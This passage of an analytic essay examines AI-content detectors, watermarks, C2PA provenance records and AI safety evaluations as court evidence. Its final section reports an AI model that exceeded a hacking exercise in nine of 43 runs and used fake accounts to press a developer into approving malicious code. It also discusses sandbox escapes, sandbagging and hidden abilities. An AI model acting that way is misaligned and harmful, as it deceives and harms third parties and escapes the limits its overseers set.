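| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (Google) | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Flux-2-Max (Black Forest Labs) | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Google) | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
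| Genuine photographs | 35.8% | 0% | 2.5% at most |

Lay participants did slightly better than chance on pictures from the two strongest generators. They called 48.5% and 51.0% of those pictures fake, but only 35.8% of the genuine photographs, and people who were purely guessing would call both kinds fake equally often. Tan and colleagues describe the results as indistinguishable from chance because 48.5% and 51.0% are about what a coin would give. A participant's judgment that a Gemini-3-Pro-Image picture is fake has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (48.5 divided by 35.8), which is far too weak to decide a case. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longer on the hard pictures.

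The general models made no errors in 800 decisions on genuine photographs, but all four classified the same 200 pictures and usually gave the same answers, so the evidence is closer to 200 trials than to 800. By the 3/*n* rule, each model's actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5%. The photographs came from public datasets and web searches, so some may have been in the models' training data.

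Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four, detected 14% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes. Dividing 14% by 1.5% gives a likelihood ratio of at least about 9 for a flag, which a court could reasonably take into account. But the model labeled the other 86% of those fakes and every genuine photograph "real", so a "real" label lowers the odds that an image is fake by only about a seventh.

Overall accuracy is especially misleading here because it depends on the share of images that are fake. GPT-5.1 was right on 41.9% of the collection, because six images in seven were fake and it caught only 32% of the fakes. If one image in 50 were fake, the same software would be right nearly 99% of the time, and a program that answered "real" to everything would be right 98% of the time.

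The models' stated confidence and explanations were no help either. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when its stated confidence was 5 out of 7, but 29% of the time when it was 7. In 96% of the cases where it answered "real", its explanation was a stock phrase about natural textures or the absence of artifacts that would fit almost any photograph. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models labeled it real with high confidence.

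Running several models does not solve the problem. If the four models' errors were independent, about 10% of the fakes would get past all four, but 38.8% did. The Justice Department wrongly assumed independence when it multiplied the error rates of two fingerprint examiners. People and models together make more varied errors, so combining them helps, but most people and most models were both wrong on 15.2% of the images.

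The purpose-built detectors did worst. UnivFD caught none of the 1,200 fakes, though its developers had designed it to handle unfamiliar generators. Another detector caught 1.2%, and the best caught 9.2%. They date from 2020 to 2023, years before any of these generators. A commercial product that its vendor keeps retraining might do much better, as Pangram did on most new text models, so the result shows how detectors perform on generators released years later, not what the best detector can do today.

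SLED-1400 contains only still images, and its participants had none of the testimony or case files that a jury has. They also knew that some pictures might be fake, which probably made them more suspicious than people usually are.

### Audio and video found online

The broadest test for sound and video uses material that people had circulated. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a detection service. The material came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages. They ran the leading open-source detectors on it and compared their scores with those on older academic benchmarks.

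The detectors were measured by the area under the curve, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The open-source detectors' scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A fall of that size from a near-perfect score leaves a detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors and open-source detectors further trained on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

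Some of the labels on the social media clips may be wrong, because someone has to judge whether each clip is fake. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by making their fake images themselves. The social media clips also date from 2024, before the current generators, whose fakes are presumably harder to detect.

### What the evidence committee heard

The deepfake panel that opened the federal evidence committee's October 2026 meeting included employees of companies that make the generators. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting them in the future. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish recent models' output from authentic material, and that such output now takes little time or money to make.

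Norder's point is about the present, and SLED-1400 mostly supports it for the strongest image generators, though people caught 93% of the fakes from one recent model. Anderson's point is a prediction. Both work on labelling AI content, the main alternative to detection, so they have expertise and perhaps a reason to favour labels.

There is a mathematical argument for Anderson's view. Suppose a detector catches a share *t* of fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine items. Whatever its design,

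*t* − *f* ≤ *d*

where *d*, the total variation distance, measures how far the generator's output differs statistically from genuine recordings, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If better generators brought *d* down to 0.05, a detector with a 1% false positive rate could catch at most 6% of fakes. But nothing guarantees that *d* will get so small. A minute of video with sound also gives a detector much more to compare than one photograph does, so small differences can add up. The forecast seems more plausible for single compressed images than for long recordings.

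The panel also included James Horan of the standards agency NIST, V. S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University, and Hany Farid of Dartmouth, probably the best-known forensic examiner of digital images. Brinsa observes that the coverage focused on the companies' warning, but Farid has also given one. In July, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported him as saying that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created to spot them.

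### How courts have managed without detectors

In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal court in Virginia had to decide whether Burnley had broken a settlement with his neighbour, Walburn, by phoning Walburn's employer. The caller gave the name Tyrone Jackson. Burnley said the voice belonged to someone else or was an AI clone of his own.

Berman's *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* reports that the court found two sworn declarations sufficient under Rule 901. In one, the man who had passed the recording to Walburn said that the company had recorded the call in the ordinary course of business and that the copy was exact. In the other, Walburn said he recognised Burnley's voice. Burnley objected that nobody had listed everyone with access to the file, but the court held that a gap in the chain of custody does not by itself defeat authentication.

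The judge then held a hearing and listened to the call. Walburn's identification was fairly weak. He had spoken to Burnley two or three times, four or five years earlier, and had sometimes heard him outside. He said the voice "sounds exactly like him", but so would a good clone. The other evidence was stronger. Burnley had earlier sworn that he contacted Walburn's previous employer with nearly identical accusations, and he declined the judge's offer to let him deny under oath that the voice was his. A detector would have added little to that refusal. Burnley also offered no evidence of cloning, so the higher burden in draft Rule 901(c) would probably not have applied.

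In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in a California state court, the plaintiffs submitted a video that supposedly showed a real witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman spoke in a disjointed monotone, that her face was blurred, and that she twitched and repeated the same expressions every few seconds. The judge concluded that the video was made with generative AI and dismissed the case as a sanction. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected the video was fake but had not proved it, and she refused.

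She was very probably right, but other judges can't rely on her method. Her video had the kind of flaws that people notice in the output of weak generators. Nobody knows how many better fakes have been accepted without question, and the detected fakes that reach the law reports will mostly be crude. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents the more general concern that the evidence rules leave authenticity to human judgment on the unstated premise that people can tell genuine media from synthetic, or at least know when they can't.

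Proving that a recording is fake is hardest for a prosecutor, who must do it beyond reasonable doubt. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, September 2026) reports that a jury acquitted an influencer in New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution. Sandle connects the verdict with the difficulty of proving that content came from AI. That may be the reason, though an acquittal alone doesn't reveal what the jurors doubted.

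### Genuine recordings called fake

The liar's dividend that the Canadian Judicial Council warned about has already reached American courts. In a trial over the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, prosecutors showed a video of the defendant at the riot, and his lawyer did not object. On cross-examination, the lawyer asked an FBI agent whether AI might have manipulated the video. When the judge asked what supported this theory, the lawyer had nothing to offer, but the judge still allowed the questions, as Audrey Mitchell recounts on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website. The Ontario judge in *Medow* was stricter. Canadian litigators expect more fakes and more accusations of this kind, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026).

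The SLED-1400 results suggest that such a hint could lead jurors to reject genuine evidence. Participants who knew that fakes might be present rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs and 51.3% of the genuine receipts. They took creases and crooked printing, which are normal on a till receipt, as signs of AI. Suppose jurors behaved the same way with 1,000 exhibits, 20 of them fake. They would catch 13 fakes and reject 351 genuine exhibits, so about 96% of what they rejected would be genuine. Jurors also have other evidence to consider, so the true figure should be lower, but the tendency to reject genuine exhibits is still worrying.

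CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. A lawyer might cite this estimate to argue that fakes are common, but it is a base rate for popular internet content. A clip from a shop's security camera, which the manager can produce on its original drive, comes from a very different population.

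A detector can't prove that a recording is genuine either, because most good fakes would also pass. The original phone, the file's history, footage of the same event from another camera and a witness who can be questioned are all better evidence. A signed provenance record might be too, if the device made one at the time of recording.

### How the two methods fare under Daubert

| Daubert factor | Classifier software | Examiner's analysis |
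|---|---|---|
| Testing | Met: researchers can run it on thousands of known items, and have | Partly met: anyone can test the physics, but few have tested the examiners |
| Peer review | Met for academic detectors; weak for commercial ones, whose training data are usually secret | Largely met for the underlying techniques |
| Error rate | Not met for an exhibit of unknown origin, because the rate changes with the generator and the file | Not met: no adequate measured rate for examiners |
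| Standards | Not met: vendors and users choose their own thresholds | Partly met: professional guides exist, but much is left to judgment |
| General acceptance | Not met as proof on its own | Better for matching a photograph to a camera than for spotting AI by eye |

The standards row could change soonest. The US Department of Homeland Security already includes deepfake detection in its tests of remote identity checks. Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that the department plans recurring tests on harder material and will name the products in the next round. A judge could then consider a dated public result for a named product, although checking a live selfie is very different from examining a forwarded voicemail.

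For now, a judge applying Rule 702 should exclude a classifier's score as proof that a recording is fake, unless the expert has tested that version of the classifier on similar files, both genuine and fake, and reports the error rates. The judge should also exclude a "no sign of AI" result as proof that a recording is genuine, because detectors miss so many fakes from the strongest generators that the result has almost no value. An examiner who can show the jury a specific inconsistency has a stronger case for testifying, provided that the opinion is limited to the inconsistency and the ordinary processing that might have caused it.

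## Are watermarks and signed provenance records better evidence?

AI-content detectors must infer from the content alone whether a machine made it. Watermarks and signed provenance records are more definite signs because a company or device adds them deliberately. Finding one can be far stronger evidence than a detector's flag, but its absence usually shows very little, since ordinary handling can remove it and many AI systems never add one.

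### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually picks each one at random from several acceptable candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices. Readers can't see the resulting pattern, but anyone with the key can test for it.

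The easiest scheme to follow is KGW, which takes its name from the initials of three of the researchers who proposed it in 2023.

1. Before each token, the software combines the previous token with the key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The favoured share, γ, might be a quarter. The division changes at every step because the previous token changes.
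2. The model raises the scores of the favoured tokens a little and then picks as usual. Where only one word will do, the boost makes no difference.
3. To check a text of *T* tokens, someone with the key reconstructs the division at each step and counts *G*, the number of favoured tokens.

People who write without the key should hit a favoured token about a quarter of the time. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

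*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The top line is the excess over the number expected by chance, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance would give 50 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text needs about 75 to reach a threshold of *z* = 4. On the usual bell curve, an unmarked text would reach that count about 3 times in 100,000.

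Length matters a great deal, because chance fluctuations shrink relative to the total as a text grows.

| Tokens in the text | Favoured tokens expected by chance | Needed for *z* = 4 | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 50% |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 305 | 30.5% |

If the watermark makes a model pick favoured tokens 40% of the time, the test would catch about 10% of the model's 50-token texts and nearly 80% of its 200-token texts.

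Google's SynthID-Text, on which Anthropic based the watermark for its Claude models, instead uses the key and the few preceding words to replace the random number that would otherwise decide each word, so the watermark doesn't make any particular word more likely overall. Detection is similar, in that someone with the key tests whether the word choices fit it better than chance would explain.

### What "3 in 100,000" assumes

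The figure comes from a formula, and four assumptions behind it can fail.

- The bell curve is only an approximation this far from the average. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 6 in 100,000.
- The formula treats every token as a separate draw. A contract that repeats a clause ten times also repeats its favoured tokens ten times, so 200 tokens may contain far fewer than 200 independent draws. A careful detector counts each repeated pair once.
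- It describes one text checked against one key. A university that checked 100,000 honest essays should expect about six false flags, and checking each of them against ten companies' keys would produce about 60.
- It assumes that the writer has not quoted or pasted in any marked text.

A black-box study could test the figure. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would have to run about 100,000 unmarked texts through the detector without a false flag to support a claimed false-flag rate of 3 in 100,000.

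Even if the figure is right, it is not the probability that a person wrote a flagged text, which also depends on the base rate. Suppose a company checks a million texts, of which 100 came from its model and 50 of those still carry a detectable mark. At a false positive rate of 6 in 100,000, it would flag those 50 and about 60 unmarked texts, so more than half its flags would be wrong.

A correct watermark result, like a correct detector flag, doesn't show that AI drafted the text. Anthropic says its watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. A student who writes an essay in Chinese and has Claude translate it will hand in a fully marked essay, because Claude chose every English word. Light proofreading leaves much less of a mark, but Anthropic has warned that even proofread text may trigger detection, according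 to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

### A test against the Daubert factors

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarks as possible court evidence: KGW, a variant called Unigram that keeps the same favoured list throughout, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. For each method, they generated 30 marked texts and ran the matching detector on those and on unmarked texts.

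| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text, open-source version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts missed before any editing | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |
| Forensic readiness score, out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |

They then used software to reword the marked texts while keeping the meaning, which removed nearly all the marks the detectors had found. Tamim and Khan concluded that all three methods fully meet only two of the five Daubert factors, testing and peer review. The methods fail on error rate and controlling standards, and they partly meet the general acceptance factor because researchers accept them but forensic practitioners do not.

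The study has serious limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The models were small, and the texts were only 50 tokens long, a length at which even a fairly strong watermark is hard to detect. Tamim and Khan did not test Google's own system, so their results don't provide an error rate for it.

The SynthID-Text detector can also answer "uncertain", and it gave that answer for 24 of the 30 marked texts and identified the other six correctly. As in the firearms studies, the error rate depends on how the researchers count inconclusive answers. Counting them as misses gives an error rate of 80%, and leaving them out gives no errors in six texts.

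The rewording result rests on fewer texts than it seems to, because the detectors had found marks in only nine, five and six texts respectively, and the researchers reworded each one several times. The 5.4% false positive rate is also uncertain, because the unmarked texts were human writing that software had reworded, and several may have come from the same original. One of the ten false flags was a standard typing-test sentence, which suggests that the test is unreliable on some familiar text.

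WaterPark, a larger study from 2025, covered ten watermarking methods, 12 kinds of attack and three models. As Tamim and Khan report it, SynthID-Text's detector found 99.8% of unaltered marked texts, so the 80% miss rate probably reflects the 50-token length of the texts more than the method. WaterPark supports Tamim and Khan on rewording. Moderate rewording cut SynthID-Text's detection rate to about half, and stronger rewording defeated most of the detectors most of the time. Results also varied by model, with KGW's detector catching 86% of one model's texts and 33% of another's after the same alteration.

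Tamim and Khan are right that no single miss rate applies to every case, but their conclusion about courts goes further than their evidence. They imagine a defence lawyer who destroys the prosecution's evidence by rewording a marked text and showing that the detector no longer responds. The reworded copy is a new text, though, and the detector's failure on it doesn't undermine the evidence from the exhibit, which still carries the mark.

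A party relying on a detected mark mainly needs a low false positive rate. For KGW, no false flags in 237 texts is compatible with a rate of up to 1.6%, as calculated in the KGW paper. Dividing the 30% of marked texts that the detector caught by 1.6% gives a likelihood ratio of at least about 19, which is useful evidence. The same calculation for SynthID-Text, using the observed rates, gives less than 4. Both ratios are far below the several thousand predicted by the formula, and a judge applying Rule 702 should ask which figure the expert has tested.

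Tamim and Khan gave each method up to five points on each of 12 criteria and required 40 points to pass. A method also had to satisfy three conditions: documented error rates, repeatable results, and a score that rewording raises less than 20% of the time. Unigram satisfied the conditions and scored exactly 40, which made it "conditionally" ready for court although it missed more watermarks than the other methods. Tamim and Khan present this as a finding about scorecards, because a method can collect points for good documentation and speed while failing at its main job. Counting how many Daubert factors a method satisfies carries the same risk.

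### Watermarks already in use

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text now carries the watermark, six of which may not mark it reliably under some settings. The watermark shows only when the model has a real choice of words. Computer code and factual statements allow few such choices, and a short passage contains too few for a reliable result.

The company's key works only for Claude, and other developers use their own keys and sometimes other methods. A negative result therefore does not show whether a person or another company's model wrote the text.

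A positive result can mislead too. Someone may have mixed Claude's marked text with unmarked writing. Tamim and Khan also cite research showing that people can forge some watermarks, and that a model trained on another model's output can pick up traces of that model's watermark. An expert who finds a watermark should be able to say how likely each of these explanations is for that particular watermark.

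Neither of Anthropic's explanations gives a false positive rate. An expert could describe the method from the published research on SynthID-Text, but the rate for Claude's version would have to come from tests with Anthropic's detector. For now, only groups such as regulators, police, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and some businesses, can use that detector.

### Signed provenance records

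The main standard for provenance records is C2PA, named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers, editing software and AI services use it, often under the name Content Credentials.

1. A camera or program writes a set of statements about the file, such as which device made it, when, and whether AI was involved.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the content even slightly.
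3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key, and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner.
4. If another program edits the file, it can add its own signed record that refers back to the earlier one.

To check a record, software recomputes the hash, tests the signature with the matching public key, and looks up whether a trusted body issued the certificate and whether anyone has since revoked it. If everything passes, that is strong proof that the content has not changed since signing and that whoever controlled the key signed the record's statements. But the signature doesn't show that the statements are true. The signer is usually a company's software or a device, so the record may not identify the person who took the picture.

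For provenance records, the error rate that matters is how often a signing system signs a false statement, and nobody appears to have measured it. The chance that two different files share a hash is negligible, but that is not the method's error rate. In DNA analysis, similarly, coincidental matches between profiles are so rare that a laboratory mix-up is often the more likely mistake.

A camera can validly sign a photo of a staged accident or of a fake image on a screen. In both cases the record would be accurate about the file but misleading about the event. Taking a screenshot, converting the format or re-saving the file can also strip out the record. The system also depends on each signer keeping its key safe and using it only when it should. Someone who stole a key could sign anything, and the signature would pass every check until someone discovered the theft.

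### The Nikon revocation

In August 2025 Nikon added a C2PA function to its Z6III camera. Owners could apply to Nikon's online service for a digital certificate and load it onto the camera, which then signed their pictures. Within about a week, Adam Horshack, a member of the photography forum DPReview, had found a serious flaw that could be exploited without stealing a key or breaking the cryptography. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he used the Z6III's multiple-exposure function to merge a blank frame with an image from a camera without C2PA, and the composite carried a valid signature.

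According to a customer notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September. It suspended the service and then revoked every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon told owners the credentials on those pictures no longer counted as proof of where they came from. Photographers who had used the function honestly therefore lost their proof too.

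PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that revoking the certificates was not a complete fix, because the tools that check the records also had to change. According to the Nikon manual, a camera goes on displaying a revoked certificate as valid until it next connects to the company's service. A forged Z6III picture would have passed verification on 3 September 2025. An expert who tells a court that a record "verified" should therefore say which tool checked it, on what date, and whether the tool looked for revocations.

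Outsiders found the flaw quickly because they could buy the camera and experiment with it. Bullet-lead analysis, by contrast, stayed in use for decades, partly because few people outside the FBI could examine how its chemists drew their conclusions. Nikon's response also compares well with the FBI's, since Nikon withdrew every affected certificate within weeks.

### When a certificate can replace a witness

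Rule 902 lists items that authenticate themselves, such as newspapers and sealed public documents. The party offering them does not need a witness to say they are genuine. In December 2017 the list gained two kinds of electronic evidence.

Rule 902(13) covers a record generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result, such as the entry log of a building's security system. Instead of testifying, a qualified person signs a certificate explaining how the system works and why its output is accurate.

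Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. The certificate usually relies on a comparison of hashes. A technician who copies a phone computes one hash from the original data and another from the copy. If the hashes match, the copy is exact for all practical purposes.

Under both rules, the party offering the record must give the other side reasonable written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. The other side can still object that the contents are hearsay or irrelevant, and can argue to the jury that the item is false.

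Suppose a driver offers a signed photograph of a damaged car. A certificate under 902(14) can establish that the court's copy is identical to the file on the driver's memory card, and one under 902(13) can support the reliability of the camera's signing system. Together they would probably satisfy Rule 901, but neither shows when the damage happened or who caused it. Before Horshack's discovery, a technician could also have wrongly certified the Z6III's signing system in good faith.

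These rules save time on points that nobody seriously contests. They don't require independent testing of the system, and the certificate may come from an employee of the party that benefits. In the United States, a company with a system like the Post Office's Horizon could have tried to authenticate its figures this way.

A certificate can establish that a particular watermark detector returned a certain score for a given text. Concluding from the score that Claude helped to write the text is an inference, and a judge should want an expert who meets Rule 702 to justify it. As with other machine output, a party might try to get the score admitted without an expert, which the redrafted Rule 707 would prevent.

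### The marking laws

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems produce in a machine-readable way, and to make them detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, which has now passed. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

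The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Because no single technique is good enough, signatories generally have to put both a signed metadata record and a hidden watermark on images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, and *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) gives the cut-off as 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

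The Code could eventually supply the controlling standards that courts consider under Daubert, but it doesn't yet set a maximum error rate. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples, including content from elsewhere, and must test their marks against both ordinary processing and deliberate tampering. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can rely on internal ones. The Code acknowledges that watermarks in plain text may be less reliable, and it lets companies restrict the detectors for them to verified experts. A company could therefore satisfy a regulator without having the figures that a judge would want.

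Signatories must let people download a signed detection result that includes a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp. In court, a lawyer could use it to prove which text someone tested, with which tool and when, but not that the result was right. Companies that replace a detector must also ensure the new one can read older marks, which should help in cases that reach trial years later.

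Maxwell (2026) reported in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, took effect at the start of August 2026 alongside the EU duty. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, as it stood in September, required a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. As far as technically feasible, the disclosure had to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", include a unique identifier, and identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The section did not cover text. Tamim and Khan treat the California law as one of the mandates their findings undermine, but their results concern only text, which makes them weak grounds for criticising it.

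Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, rewrote the state's detection and provenance duties and removed the exemption for systems with a million or fewer monthly users. Earlier amendments had extended the act to large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices. A lawyer relying on a California disclosure will need to know which version of the law applied when the system made the file.

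### A present mark and a missing one

| | If the examiner finds it | If the examiner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Evidence that the provider's model chose many of the words, with a strength that depends on the tested false positive rate | Little: the text may be short or reworded, or another model may have written it |
| Signed record from an AI tool | The tool made or processed the file, provided that its key was secure | Almost nothing: a screenshot or a re-save can strip it |
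| Signed record from a camera | The camera signed this file and nobody has altered it since | Almost nothing: many cameras don't sign their pictures |

A positive watermark result can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose a court thinks it equally likely that AI did or did not write a text of several hundred words. Suppose also that 70% of AI texts come from models whose marks the examiner can check, that the examiner detects half of those marks, and that the detector wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,000. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 350 and raises the probability of AI use from 50% to 99.7%. A negative result lowers it only to about 39%, so a missing mark gives a defendant only weak evidence of human authorship.

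As more providers comply with the marking laws, a missing mark should become somewhat more informative. By 2 February 2027, signatories to the EU Code must also offer a common way of finding or querying one another's detectors, so an examiner should no longer have to contact each company separately. But people can run some AI models on their own computers, where nobody can ensure that the output is marked. Cameras that sign their pictures may help courts more, because someone with a genuine recording has good reason to keep its provenance record intact. Tan and colleagues recommend combining such records with trained human reviewers and software screening.

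## Can a safety evaluation meet the tests for scientific evidence?

A safety evaluation concerns an AI model, whereas a detector's verdict, a watermark or a provenance record concerns a single file. A party will usually offer an evaluation to show what the model could do or how it tended to behave. After a disaster, the victims' lawyer might point to a test in which the model did something dangerous, and the developer might point to the tests it passed. The victims' lawyer has the easier job under Rule 702, because a test in which the model did something shows that it could. The value of a passed test depends on how reliably the test catches the problem, and nobody has measured that for the gravest dangers.

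### From a harm to a decision

Developers report most of their evaluations in a system card, a long document that comes out with each new model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews its card and quotes the results of a biology trial, which has the same parts as almost any other evaluation:

1. The harm. Anthropic wanted to know how much the model could help people who were trying to make a biological weapon. The trial bears on CB-2, the second of the company's thresholds for this danger.
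2. The tasks. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the participants worked on other problems. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths.
3. Elicitation, meaning the effort made to draw out the most a model can do. Teams of people, at least one of them made up of phage experts, worked with the model against a limit of 16 hours.
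4. Grading. Graders scored the teams' written reports, marked them out of 10 for feasibility, and estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model.
5. The score. No report scored above 3 for feasibility. The graders put the work at 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier Claude model. Of the 16 participants in the phage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished in time without it, as did 14 of 16 in the other.
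6. The threshold. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.
7. The inference. People outside the trial could not get that degree of help from the model either.

Errors can enter at every step. The time saved, for example, was estimated from graders' guesses about how long the work would have taken and participants' opinions of what they could have done alone. Measuring it directly would require other teams to attempt the same tasks without the model. Participants who worked together probably also influenced each other, so the 16 people gave fewer than 16 independent opinions.

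Elicitation was also imperfect. Teams reported significant operational problems, which the card attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's ability. A group that had solved those problems might have got better performance from the same model.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed it. The lack of a stated threshold is a serious gap for a court, and PCAST called for the analysis to be fixed in advance to prevent such gaps. If each new model scores a little higher than the last and nobody has set a threshold, a developer can call every increase too small.

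The card's specific criticisms of the model are better evidence than its averages. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and mistook minor variations on existing work for novelty. An expert could show a jury examples of both. Mowshowitz worries that someone will find a way around these failures, and doubts this kind of trial would give warning of it.

### Doing a dangerous thing and failing to do it

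In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the safeguards that limit hacking in Anthropic's general-release models were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes.

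An expert needs very little theory to tell a jury what a model did in an evaluation. The model did these things without anyone asking, which shows that it was able to do them. The finding can still be wrong if the answer to a test question was in the model's training data, a tester helped too much, or a grader misread the result, but someone can usually check for these errors in the records of the run.

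A model can get the same failing score on a dangerous task for several reasons. It may lack the ability, or the testers may not have given it the prompt, tools or time it needed to succeed. It may also have refused because of its training, or deliberately performed below its best, which researchers call sandbagging.

Elicitation makes a large difference to scores. Much of it consists of scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a long task in steps. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* lists scaffolding among the things still advancing the frontier. Better scaffolding developed after a test may therefore give a model abilities it did not show during the test, even if the testers reported their results honestly.

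A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when the test has a lower false negative rate. Suppose a court initially gives a model a 50% chance of having the ability, and models without it never pass. If 95% of capable models pass the test, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If 70% pass, the chance falls to 23%, and if only 30% pass, it falls to 41%, which is little different from the original 50%.

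Nobody can say which of those cases applies. In a fingerprint study, the researchers know which prints came from the same finger, but testers who examine a new model for the ability to help make a weapon don't already know whether it has that ability, since the purpose of the test is to find out.

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough. This is close to a black-box study of elicitation, and the result is encouraging. But the researchers had chosen which abilities to hide and how to hide them. An ability that no one knows to look for, or one that a much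 stronger model hides to serve its own goals, could be harder to bring out, so the success rate doesn't carry over to the cases that matter most.

### How much a score can support

Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 300 independent runs. By the 3/*n* rule, its true rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a model given a million similar tasks a day would commit 10,000 harmful acts a day. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs.

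Small samples also make bad results imprecise. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but a 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%. If the true rate were 21% and AISI had stopped after ten runs, there would have been about a one in ten chance of seeing no such behaviour.

Comparisons between models are harder still. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely than its predecessor to escape a sandbox, an environment meant to contain a program. Help Net Security (November 2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

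Take an illustrative 1,000 runs for each model. The standard error of the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

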